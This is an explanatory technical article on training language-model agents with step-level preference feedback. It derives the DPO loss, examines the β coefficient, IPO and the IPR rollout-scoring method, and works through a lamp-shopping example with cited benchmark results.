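# Preference optimisation from step-level feedback for language model agents

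## Agents, steps and the feedback they can be given

Preference optimisation from step-level feedback is a family of methods for training language model agents. A language model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a website, a database or a set of software tools, and reads the result of each action before taking the next. A person, a program or another model judges individual actions. Developers turn those judgements into pairs of a better and a worse action, and training shifts probability from the worse action towards the better one. The methods draw on the older practices of grading individual steps in a mathematical solution and training chat models on comparisons between whole answers. Applying these practices to agents is harder because each action changes what the agent will see next, and the merit of an action may not show until many steps later.

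### The agent loop

An agent starts from a task, x. At step t it produces an action, a_t. The environment executes the action and returns an observation, o_t, which might be a web page, the output of a query or an error message. When the agent chooses its next action it has in front of it the history, which consists of the task and everything that has happened since:

s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

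The notation follows *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026). The loop ends when the agent issues a finishing action or runs out of permitted steps, and the whole sequence is called a trajectory. The policy, π(a_t | s_t), is the model seen as a probability distribution over the actions the agent might take after a given history.

*ReAct* (2022) added free text to the things an agent can do, so the model writes out some reasoning before it acts. Most later work treats the reasoning and the command that follows as one action. Such an action may be hundreds of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model emits one at a time), and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

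For example, a shopping agent might have to buy a lamp for under $40. Its first action is a search for "lamp", and the observation is a page of results. The history s_2 now holds the task, the search and the results. The agent could next apply the site's price filter or buy the first result, which costs $55. Anyone who reads the task will prefer the filter. These two actions, taken after the same history, form a preference pair in which the filter is preferred and the purchase is dispreferred.

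### Imitation, and why small errors compound

Before any of this, the model has to be able to do the task at all, and developers usually get it that far by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on expert trajectories. The expert is often a stronger model. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, for instance, prompted GPT-4 to carry out the tasks and kept only the trajectories that ended correctly. Training then minimises

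−Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)

over the expert's actions, which makes each of them more probable after the history in which the expert took it. The observations serve as context only, since the agent does not have to learn to write web pages.

The weakness is that expert trajectories contain only the situations that an expert gets into. A small mistake takes the agent into a situation the data doesn't cover. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's choice there as close to random, which takes it further off course. If an agent looking for a lamp ends up on a page of lampshades, its training data may contain no example of going back.

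Suppose an agent trained by imitation errs with probability ε at each step while its history resembles those in its training data, and errs at every step once it no longer does. A mistake at step t of a T-step task then leads to up to T − t more, and the expected total is roughly εT²/2. With ε at 1 per cent and 20 steps, that is about two mistakes per trajectory, compared with 0.2 for an agent able to recover. This is the worst case, and in real environments an agent can often recover from a mistake, but it explains why imitation that looks excellent step by step can fail on long tasks. The mismatch between training and deployment histories is usually called covariate shift.

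This problem affects language agents in a particular way, because their own earlier text is part of the history. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied agents that repair software over as many as 80 steps. They let the model being trained begin each task, handed over to an expert at a random step, and trained only on what the expert did from there. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, this gave a relative improvement over plain imitation of 14 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues generated histories with a mixture of expert and student, and had the expert label them. Their 8-billion-parameter agent resolved 29.8 per cent of the bugs, 3.6 percentage points more than with the best other training method they tried.

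So it helps to train the agent on situations it gets into itself. However, both remedies need access to an expert who can do the task better than the agent. Their data also contain only actions to imitate, with none marked as actions to avoid. Preference pairs include such marked actions, provided somebody can tell which action was bad.

### Outcome feedback, process feedback and credit assignment

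Outcome feedback is a judgement of the finished trajectory, while process feedback, or step-level feedback, is a judgement of its individual steps. Most agent environments give only outcome feedback, as Xiong and colleagues point out, and even those that report progress on subgoals do so sparsely.

WebShop, a simulated shop stocked with 1.18 million real products, uses a typical outcome score. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the purchase satisfies, scaled down if the product is of the wrong type. A request for a brass lamp under $40 has two conditions, so a brass lamp at $55 earns 0.5. (Unlike the shop in the lamp example, WebShop has no price filter.) Careless behaviour can still score fairly well. A fixed rule that pastes the instruction into the search box and buys the first result averaged 45.6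 points out of 100, although it satisfied the whole request in only 9.6 per cent of tasks.

The score does not show where things went wrong. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) prints two WebShop trajectories for the same request, a hair treatment in the "3pc" option for under $40. Both agents ran the same search and opened the same product. One then selected the option, bought the item and scored 1.0; the other bought it without selecting the option and scored 0.5. The second agent's first two actions were therefore correct, but its score of 0.5 applies equally to all three. Working out which steps deserve blame or praise is called the credit assignment problem.

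The same problem arises just as much in successful trajectories. An agent that buys the first lamp without looking at the price will sometimes get one for $35. Lauffer and colleagues found a less trivial example, in which some of their software agents repeatedly read the same files in chunks but still produced a patch that passed every test. Training on those trajectories reinforced the loops and could severely damage the model, so they filtered those trajectories out.

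*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies two standard reinforcement learning terms for judging individual steps, value and advantage, to agents. The value of a history is the reward the policy can expect from that point on. The advantage of an action is the expected reward after taking it, minus that value. Suppose that after s_2 the lamp agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time if it applies the filter and never if it buys the $55 lamp, and that it currently chooses each half the time. The value of s_2 is then 0.4, and the advantages are +0.4 for the filter and −0.4 for the purchase, so the earlier search is not penalised for the bad purchase.

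The idea of judging steps came from mathematics, where early results were mixed. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school problems. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5 per cent of them wrong, nearly the same as the 22.3 per cent for a model trained to imitate worked solutions. However, 19.8 per cent of the first model's correct answers had a faulty step in their reasoning, compared with 11.4 per cent of the second's. Both of these figures are rough because of disagreement among the human raters.

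Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) obtained a clearer result in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions and used them to train a process reward model. A reward model is a separate model that outputs a score, and a process reward model scores individual steps. They used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 candidates per question, its picks were right 72.9 per cent of the time, against 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers. They did not train the policy, the model that wrote the solutions, against the reward model's scores, so the experiment shows that step labels produce a better reward model but leaves open whether they produce a better policy.

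The mathematical notion of a good step also does not fully carry over to agent tasks. A line of algebra is right or wrong when it is written. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an agent's action is not clear-cut, and developers must estimate it from what eventually happens. A search for "lamp", for example, can only be more or less useful. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) separate labels that record whether a step is correct in itself from labels that estimate how much it contributes to a right result. The two can conflict. If the first lamp does cost $35, buying it without checking is a careless step with an excellent expected outcome, and the choice of label determines whether training encourages it.

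### The test environments

A few environments, including WebShop, recur in the experiments. They differ in task length and in how finely they grade the result, both of which matter for credit assignment. In Song and colleagues' data, expert trajectories average 4.9 steps in WebShop, 10.1 in ALFWorld and 14.4 in ScienceWorld.

- ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), is a text version of six kinds of household task, such as heating an object and putting it away, and the agent either succeeds or fails.
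- ScienceWorld, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), simulates elementary science experiments in text, with 30 tasks and a score between 0 and 1 that rises as the agent reaches subgoals.
- InterCodeSQL is the database part of Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues' *InterCode* (2023): the agent answers questions by querying a database, and its score depends on how far the records it retrieves overlap with the correct ones.
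- GAIA, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), has 466 questions for general assistants, each with one short, checkable answer that takes browsing, file reading or other tools to find.
- ColBench, which Zhou and colleagues built, has the agent write a Python function or a web page over at most ten rounds with a simulated human collaborator, and gives a reward only at the end.

Scores on these tests go out of date quickly. When GAIA appeared, GPT-4 with plugins answered 15 per cent of its questions and people answered 92 per cent. By October 2025, the best agent on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) had reached 64.8 per cent on GAIA's public part. Most of the training experiments use small open models, so their results are much more useful for comparing methods than for measuring what agents can do.

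### Two routes from feedback to a trained agent

There are two ways to use feedback to change the policy. One is to fit a reward model that scores the agent's actions, then use a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring actions more likely. The other is to train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. The best-known method for this is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

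Both routes need something to stop the policy from drifting away from the competence it acquired in fine-tuning. Drift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and a fixed earlier copy, the reference policy. To calculate it, one divides each action's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference, takes the logarithm, and averages the results, weighting each action by its probability under the trained policy. If the reference splits evenly between the price filter and the hasty purchase, and training moves the split to 90–10, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 in natural logarithms. Identical policies have a divergence of zero.

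Training the agent directly on preference pairs is simpler because it requires neither a separate reward model nor new interaction with the environment during each update. However, a reward model can score actions that don't appear in the preference pairs, although those scores may be wrong.

Song and colleagues applied preference optimisation to whole trajectories in a method called exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on expert trajectories and let it attempt each training task once. When its reward differed from the expert's, they paired the two trajectories, marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The improved agent then collected new failures for another round. The average reward rose from 63.1 to 67.4 on WebShop and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. In their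 experiments, reinforcement learning on the outcome reward gained a point on WebShop but reduced the reward on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 60.0 to 22.1. Further rounds of ETO eventually made the agents worse, which the researchers attributed to overfitting on a fixed set of expert trajectories.

ETO compares trajectories as if the losing agent had gone wrong from its first action, which Song and colleagues list as a limitation. In the lamp task, it would penalise the harmless search as well as the purchase. They also tried comparing individual actions. They replayed the expert's trajectory up to some step, let the agent continue from there, and used the final rewards to decide whether the expert's next action or the agent's was better. With the settings that had worked for whole trajectories, the WebShop score fell to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a stronger constraint to stay close to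 the reference policy brought it back to 62.8, still just below the score of the imitation-trained agent they had started from. They suspected that the final reward was too crude a measure of the quality of a single action.

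## The direct preference loss, the reference policy and β

In DPO, a coefficient called β sets how closely training holds the agent to its reference policy. Song and colleagues had to tighten this constraint. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the loss, including β, for a chat model that gives one answer to one prompt. For an agent, the history s replaces the prompt and the next action a replaces the answer. The algebra stays the same as long as both actions in a pair follow the same history.

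### Deriving the loss

Suppose each action a that could follow a history s has a reward r(s, a). Nobody observes this number, but people's choices depend on it. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. With a⁺ for the preferred action and a⁻ for the dispreferred one,

P(a⁺ beats a⁻ | s) = σ(r(s, a⁺) − r(s, a⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

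The logistic function σ converts the difference between two actions' rewards into the probability that the first is preferred. An action wins half of its comparisons against one with an equal reward, 73 per cent if its reward is higher by 1, and 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can show only how much better one action is than another.

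A developer could now fit a reward model to the labels and train the agent against it, which is the longer of the two routes from feedback to a policy. The training stage would look for the policy that maximises

Σ_a π(a|s) r(s, a) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The sum is the average reward, and β is the price of each unit of divergence from the reference policy, π_ref.

For a single history, a few lines of algebra solve this problem exactly. Writing the divergence as an average and dividing everything by −β turns the task into minimising

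Σ_a π(a|s) [ log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) − r(s, a)/β ]

Because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the other logarithm:

Σ_a π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / [π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β)] )

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators added up to one over all actions. They add up instead to a normalising term,

Z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β)

Dividing each denominator by Z(s) produces a proper probability distribution,

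π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(s). The policy has no influence on Z(s), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself: the reference probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's reward, then rescaled.

Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, because Z(s) is a sum over every text the model might write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

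r(s, a) = β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) + β log Z(s)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. The term β log Z(s) is the same for both actions, so it drops out of the subtraction:

P(a⁺ beats a⁻ | s) = σ( β log(π*(a⁺|s) / π_ref(a⁺|s)) − β log(π*(a⁻|s) / π_ref(a⁻|s)) )

The shared history matters because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the normalising term Z depends on the history. If two actions follow different histories, their normalising terms differ and do not cancel. The same problem arises when comparing whole trajectories.

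The last step puts the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π* and adjusts its weights θ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For one pair the DPO loss is

L = −log σ(βm)

where the margin m is the difference between the two log ratios:

m = log(π_θ(a⁺|s) / π_ref(a⁺|s)) − log(π_θ(a⁻|s) / π_ref(a⁻|s))

Training averages this loss over all pairs. Each pair requires four log probabilities, two from the model being trained and two from the frozen reference. There is no reward model to fit, but β times the log ratio behaves like an estimate of reward, and researchers have since used it as one.

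### Which tokens count

An action's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. The sum excludes the text that the environment returns because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the probability of that text cancels in the ratio of the trained policy to the reference. The probability of a run of steps is the product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. A shop returns the same page for the search "lamp" whichever model typed it, so the environment's probabilities are equal under both policies.

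For a single step, the loss covers only the agent's reasoning and its command. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a study of models that use external tools, applies this loss to step-level pairs and draws each new batch of pairs from the latest version of the model. Comparing longer runs requires summing over several actions, and researchers disagree about how to weight them.

### β as a temperature

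In a comment in their published code, Rafailov and colleagues describe β as a "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty". The name fits because the formula for π* divides every reward by β before taking the exponential. A high β shrinks the differences in reward between actions and keeps the policy close to the reference, while a low β magnifies them until the best action gets nearly all the probability. This differs from the sampling temperature, which changes how randomly a finished model picks its tokens without changing its weights.

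Suppose the fine-tuned shopping agent, looking at its first page of results, applies the price filter with probability 0.2 and buys the $55 lamp with probability 0.4. Other actions, such as turning to the next page, share the remaining 0.4. Let the filter have reward 1 and everything else reward 0. The formula for π* then gives these optimal policies:

| β | Probability of filter | Probability of purchase | Odds, filter to purchase | KL from reference |
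|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference policy) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 3.7 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 11,000 | 1.61 |

At β = 0.5, always choosing the filter earns a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.5 × 1.61, for a score of about 0.2. The untrained agent also scores 0.2, since it picks the filter a fifth of the time and incurs no penalty. The compromise in the table scores 0.41, higher than either. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always choosing the filter is only 0.16, and the optimal policy almost always chooses it.

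A lead in reward equal to β multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. The coefficient therefore has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards: doubling β and all the rewards together leaves the optimal policy where it was. In DPO the labels fix that scale, because a lead of 1 means winning 73 per cent of comparisons. If labellers truly prefer a⁺ with probability p, the margin that minimises the loss is

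m = logit(p) / β, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Wills, Li and colleagues prove the general result in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) that a predictor free to take any value minimises this kind of loss only when it equals the log odds of the preference. For p = 0.9 the log odds are about 2.2, so the optimal margin is 4.4 at β = 0.5 and 22 at β = 0.1. A margin of 4.4 raises the odds of the preferred action over the other 81-fold, and a margin of 22 raises them by a factor of about 3.5 billion. So at β = 0.1, the ideal policy is almost deterministic even when one labeller in ten disputes the preference.

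Such a margin is reachable because actions are long. If the preferred action has 300 tokens, raising the probability of each by about 8 per cent produces a margin of 22, even if the probability of the dispreferred action doesn't change. Small shifts in wording add up in the same way, so a large margin does not prove that the agent would now choose a different action.

The coefficient β has two roles in DPO, as Zhao notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning. It weights the divergence penalty in the original problem and multiplies the margin in the loss. A larger β pushes the policy harder at the start, but the push fades at a smaller margin, so the policy ends up nearer the reference. This can mislead readers of the code, where a larger β looks like a stronger push overall. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*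 (2026), however, β is the reciprocal of the penalty's strength, so a high value means a loose constraint.

### One pair, worked through

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference. Both log ratios are then zero, so the margin is zero and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693 whatever the value of β.

If training raises the probability of the filter from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers that of the purchase from 0.4 to 0.3, the log ratios are log(0.3/0.2) = 0.405 for the filter and log(0.3/0.4) = −0.288 for the purchase. Their difference is 0.693, or log 2, because the odds of the filter relative to the purchase have doubled from one half to one. The starting loss is also log 2, but this is a coincidence. The loss is now −log σ(0.069) = 0.659 at β = 0.1 and −log σ(0.347) = 0.535 at β = 0.5. The same change in behaviour therefore reduces the loss by 5 per cent at β = 0.1 and by 23 per cent at β =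 0.5.

The gradient of the loss tells the optimiser which way to change the weights and how far:

∇L = −β σ(−βm) [ ∇log π_θ(a⁺|s) − ∇log π_θ(a⁻|s) ]

The optimiser steps against the gradient, so the bracket raises the log probability of the filter and lowers that of the purchase. The factor σ(−βm) weights this pair by the probability that the purchase is preferred to the filter, according to the current policy read as a model of preferences. It starts at 0.5. Once both actions have probability 0.3, it is 0.483 for β = 0.1 and 0.414 for β = 0.5. It falls to 0.1 only when the margin reaches 22 for β = 0.1 or 4.4 for β = 0.5, which are the optimal margins when the filter is preferred 90 per cent of the time.

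When the policy favours the rejected action in a pair more than the reference policy does, the factor rises above a half and training concentrates on that pair. Pairs with a comfortable margin contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make a language model's output degenerate. This makes sense because, with a constant weight, the loss would keep pushing log π_θ(a⁻|s) down with the same strength however low it already was, and a logarithm has no lower bound.

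### What the reference policy does

The reference probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the bracket in the gradient. They influence training only through the weight, to which *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* attributes their anchoring effect. For example, suppose the current policy gives the preferred and rejected actions a probability of 0.3 each after two different histories. The reference gave them 0.2 and 0.4 after the first history, and 0.4 and 0.2 after the second. The margin is therefore +0.69 in the first case, where the agent has improved, and −0.69 in the second, where it has got worse. At β = 0.5, the weights are 0.414 and 0.586.

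The loss thus measures change from a starting point, not the quality of the resulting choice. An agent that moves from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.3 still buys the overpriced lamp as often as it applies the filter. Wills and colleagues stress that the ratio can move the right way without making the preferred action the more probable one, and that both actions may lose probability as it moves. Such falls are a real difficulty in training. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.1 would give the same margin and loss as 0.3 and 0.3, with the missing probability now on actions that nobody has compared. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) concludes more generally that DPO keeps the ratio between the two actions near the reference's ratio without keeping either probability near its reference value. That is a weaker restraint than the KL penalty in the original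 problem, which covers every action.

The reference must also give both actions a reasonable probability. The formula for π* multiplies reference probabilities, so an action with probability zero under the reference also has probability zero under π*, whatever its reward. Rafailov and colleagues' proof therefore assumes that every reference probability is above zero. A language model meets this condition in theory, but Zhao observes that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small.

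Suppose an expert's action has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy. Making it ten times as likely adds 2.3 to the margin, as much as raising another action's probability from 0.05 to 0.5. The second change alters the agent's behaviour, but after the first the agent still almost never takes the expert's action. Similarly, training can cut a dispreferred action's probability from one in a million to one in a billion, which lowers the loss considerably without affecting what the agent does.

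The derivation therefore fits best when both actions come from the reference policy. When the comparisons come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference. They did this for a dialogue dataset whose responses came from an unknown model. Supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories serves the same purpose for agents, but only for histories that experts reach. For other histories, the most reliable way to find two plausible actions is to sample both from the agent.

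### Where the derivation's assumptions give way

Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often labellers prefer A to B and B to C determines how often they must prefer A to C. If they choose the filter over the next page 73 per cent of the time, and the next page over the purchase 73 per cent of the time, each difference in reward is 1, and the model requires them to choose the filter over the purchase 88 per cent of the time. If they do so only 75 per cent of the time, they still rank the three actions consistently, but no set of rewards reproduces all three figures. Wills and colleagues measure this failure by adding up the log odds around a loop of three actions, which gives zero if the model holds. They show that a larger network cannot remove the resulting error, because it comes from the form of the loss.

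Fitting a reward model first has the same defect. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that DPO and a reward model fitted to the same comparisons lead to the same optimal policy even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, provided the best-fitting rewards are finite. Inconsistent labels are therefore no reason to prefer a reward model to DPO.

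The derivation also assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to actions after any history, and the two routes differ when this assumption fails. A real network has far fewer weights than there are histories and actions, so changing the weights to fit one pair affects the fit to others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then selects the closest reward function the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

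Their example has three actions with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number, θ. The actions' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1 respectively, so raising θ makes the first action more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third actions, training raises θ, because the first is better than the third. But this also makes the second action, which has the highest reward, less likely, and the average reward ends up lower than before training. This happens even with infinitely many error-free labels. Exact optimisation of the same policy against the true reward could never do worse than the starting point.

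A network with billions of weights is much less constrained than this, and the analysis holds strictly only for large β, where the policy stays near the reference. Still, Gopalan and colleagues report that a corrected loss, AuxDPO, consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO on real language models. For step-level data, then, the mix of pairs matters as well as their accuracy. An agent's early histories resemble one another and can dominate a dataset, while an error page that appears once in a hundred tasks supplies few pairs. Because all histories share the same weights, training will favour the common ones.

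### When every label is certain

The optimal margin, logit(p)/β, grows without limit as p approaches 1. At β = 0.5, the margin is 4.4 for a 90 per cent preference, 9.2 for 99 per cent and 13.8 for 99.9 per cent. For a preference that always goes the same way, it is infinite however large β is.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start their argument from the original problem. If a⁺ always beats a⁻, the Bradley–Terry model can match this only with an infinite difference in reward. With that difference, the formula for π* gives a⁻ zero probability for every value of the coefficient, so the divergence penalty no longer restrains the policy.

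Even if real preferences are never quite certain, the loss depends on the labels in the dataset, which can be unanimous by chance. If the true preference for an action is 80 per cent, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time. The problem is worse in step-level datasets. Long histories hardly ever recur word for word, so most pairs have exactly one label, and the observed preference is 100 per cent. When a program creates pairs by comparing two step scores, it always labels the higher-scoring step as preferred, however small the difference.

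Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues isolated the effect by training policies that were tables of three probabilities. Each pair of actions appeared once in the data, in a consistent order. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top action at every strength of penalty they tried. They also found that an action that never won a comparison fell to zero probability regardless of the penalty. They argue that this should be common in practice, because when there are many possible actions, many will appear in the data only once.

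A separate reward model offers some protection here, somewhat by accident. Developers regularise reward models, and in practice these models underfit, so the rewards stay finite even when the labels are unanimous. The penalty can then balance them. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimisation (IPO). They trace the trouble to the log odds, which stretch the scale near certainty: moving from a 99 to a 99.6 per cent preference counts as much as moving from 50 to 73. IPO maximises the probability of winning a comparison instead, with the same KL penalty, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The resulting loss for a pair, up to a constant factor, is

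L_IPO = (m − 1/(2β))²

The margin now has a finite target, and because the error is squared, the loss also pushes the margin back down if it overshoots. The target is 1 at β = 0.5 and 5 at β = 0.1. In the lamp example, where the reference odds are one half, these margins give odds of 1.4 and 74 in favour of the filter. If labels conflict, the best margin shrinks to (2p − 1)/(2β). For a 90 per cent preference (p = 0.9) at β = 0.1, this is 4, compared with 22 for DPO.

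IPO makes β work as intended for unanimous labels, but it gives every pair with the same label the same target, whether the dispreferred action was to buy a lamp for $41 or one for $400. Like DPO, it also controls only the ratio of the two actions' probabilities. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four actions and left language models to later work.

The original DPO experiments provide a partial answer. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to mark the more positive text in each of the six pairs as preferred. The labels were therefore deterministic, and the best continuation for each opening won every comparison. Yet DPO achieved more reward at each level of divergence from the reference policy than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement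 learning algorithm for this purpose, even when PPO had access to the classifier's own scores.

The two findings are compatible. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated their policies after every 100 training steps, so their comparison includes many policies from partway through training, while the certain-label argument concerns the policy that training would eventually reach. DPO can produce good policies before it reaches a bad one. With unanimous labels, the number of updates and the learning rate therefore help limit how far the policy moves from the reference, which is β's role in the derivation. Song and colleagues' step-level labels were unanimous, which is consistent with their need for a lower learning rate as well as a stronger constraint.

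## Pairs from rollouts and search trees

When Song and colleagues compared individual actions, they judged each one by a single continuation of the task, and the resulting agent did slightly worse than imitation alone. A single continuation is weak evidence of an action's quality, because later mistakes or luck also affect the result. Averaging the results of several continuations gives a better estimate. A continuation run to the end of the task is called a rollout, and estimating an average by random sampling is called the Monte Carlo method. Developers can use this method to score every step even though the environment gives a score only for the final result.

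### Scoring a step by finishing the task

Xiong and colleagues built their method, iterative step-level process refinement (IPR), on such scores. To score an action a_t after a history s_t, IPR executes the action and lets a fixed model, the scorer, finish the task N times. If the rollouts earn outcome rewards R_1 to R_N, the step score is

q(s_t, a_t) = (R_1 + … + R_N) / N

The last action of a trajectory has no steps after it, so its score is the outcome reward. The scorer is the agent after supervised fine-tuning. It samples N = 5 rollouts from each earlier action, at a temperature of 1, which makes them differ. If a shopping agent applies the price filter and the five rollouts from there earn 1, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the filter's score is their average, 0.8.

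The score estimates the reward to expect after the action. For two actions after the same history, comparing scores amounts to comparing advantages.

### Where the agent departs from the expert

IPR obtains its two actions much as Song and colleagues did. At each step t it gives the agent the expert's first t − 1 steps, and the agent chooses its own action, â_t, and carries on to the end of the task. IPR scores both actions and records a mistake only if the expert's action leads by more than a margin τ,

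q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_t, â_t) > τ

and the agent's own run also earned a lower outcome reward than the expert's. The expert trajectories all ended correctly, so this second condition amounts to the agent falling short of full marks.

Suppose the expert applies the price filter, which scores 0.8, and the agent buys the $55 lamp, which ends the task with a reward of 0.5. The gap of 0.3 exceeds the threshold τ that Xiong and colleagues set for WebShop (0.01) and InterCodeSQL (0.1), but not the one for ALFWorld (0.5).

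In each IPR pair, the preferred side is everything the expert did from step t to the end, and the dispreferred side is everything the agent did from step t, not just the two actions at that step. If the agent made one mistake and then acted sensibly, training penalises the sensible actions too.

IPR can mark only the expert's action as preferred in these comparisons, so an agent gains nothing from finding a shorter route than the expert's. The shared histories also all come from the expert, so no comparison starts from a situation that the agent's own actions led to.

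### Training on the pairs

The training loss adds three terms with equal weight:

L = −log σ(β m_whole) − log σ(β m_rest) − log π_θ(winning trajectory | x)

The margins m_rest and m_whole compare, respectively, the two remainders from step t and complete trajectories by their outcome, as in ETO. The last term is an ordinary imitation loss on the winning trajectory. Xiong and colleagues added it because DPO controls only the difference between the winning and losing sides, and an agent usually has far fewer right actions than wrong ones. The improved agent then goes through the expert trajectories again and produces new pairs for another round.

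The IPR experiments compare it with several other ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. One of these, Step-PPO, uses reinforcement learning on the step scores instead of the outcome reward. All figures are average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 60.6 |
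| PPO on outcomes | 64.2 | 52.4 | 22.1 | 29.1 | 42.0 |
| Step-PPO | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 | 66.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 69.4 |

Some of these leads are small. On the 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, IPR completed about three more than ETO. But IPR also beat ETO on both WebShop and InterCodeSQL with each of three other base models, by 2.3 to 5.8 points.

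Removing one term of IPR's loss at a time shows how much each contributes. Without the step-level pairs, IPR scored 4.9 points lower on WebShop, 3.3 lower on InterCodeSQL and 4.5 lower on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. Without the whole-trajectory pairs, it scored only 1.1 to 2.3 points lower. Removing the imitation term had the largest effect, reducing the scores to 61.8, 31.7 and 64.9. The last two are below those of the imitation-trained agent that IPR started from.

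IPR beats Step-PPO on every test, but without its imitation term it loses to Step-PPO on all three tests in the ablation. These results therefore do not establish that preference pairs use step scores better than PPO does. Step scores do seem to help both methods. They raised PPO's average from 42.0 to 64.8, mostly by preventing its collapse on ALFWorld.

The number of rounds also matters. IPR's WebShop scores over five rounds were 63.6, 63.7, 68.2, 71.3 and 68.1. Its scores also peaked in the fourth round on InterCodeSQL, and in the third on ALFWorld. Xiong and colleagues attribute the later decline to overfitting. They report the best round for both IPR and ETO. If they had used IPR's WebShop score from one round earlier or later, its lead over ETO's reported score would have been less than a point instead of 3.9.

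The IPR paper reports that training on WebShop with eight A100 GPUs took 5.3 hours for IPR, 2.5 for ETO and 1 for SFT. But the 5.3 hours cover only three rounds of IPR, after which its score was 68.2, and it needed a fourth round to reach 71.3.

To save the computation that rollouts require, they also trained a model to predict step scores from 70,000 scored WebShop actions. The agent scored 68.9 when trained on pairs based on these predictions, compared with 67.4 for ETO and 71.3 with pairs from actual rollouts. A Llama 3 agent, whose actions were not in the predictor's training data, scored 70.6 with predicted step scores, 66.2 with ETO and 72.0 with actual rollouts.

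### How far to trust five rollouts

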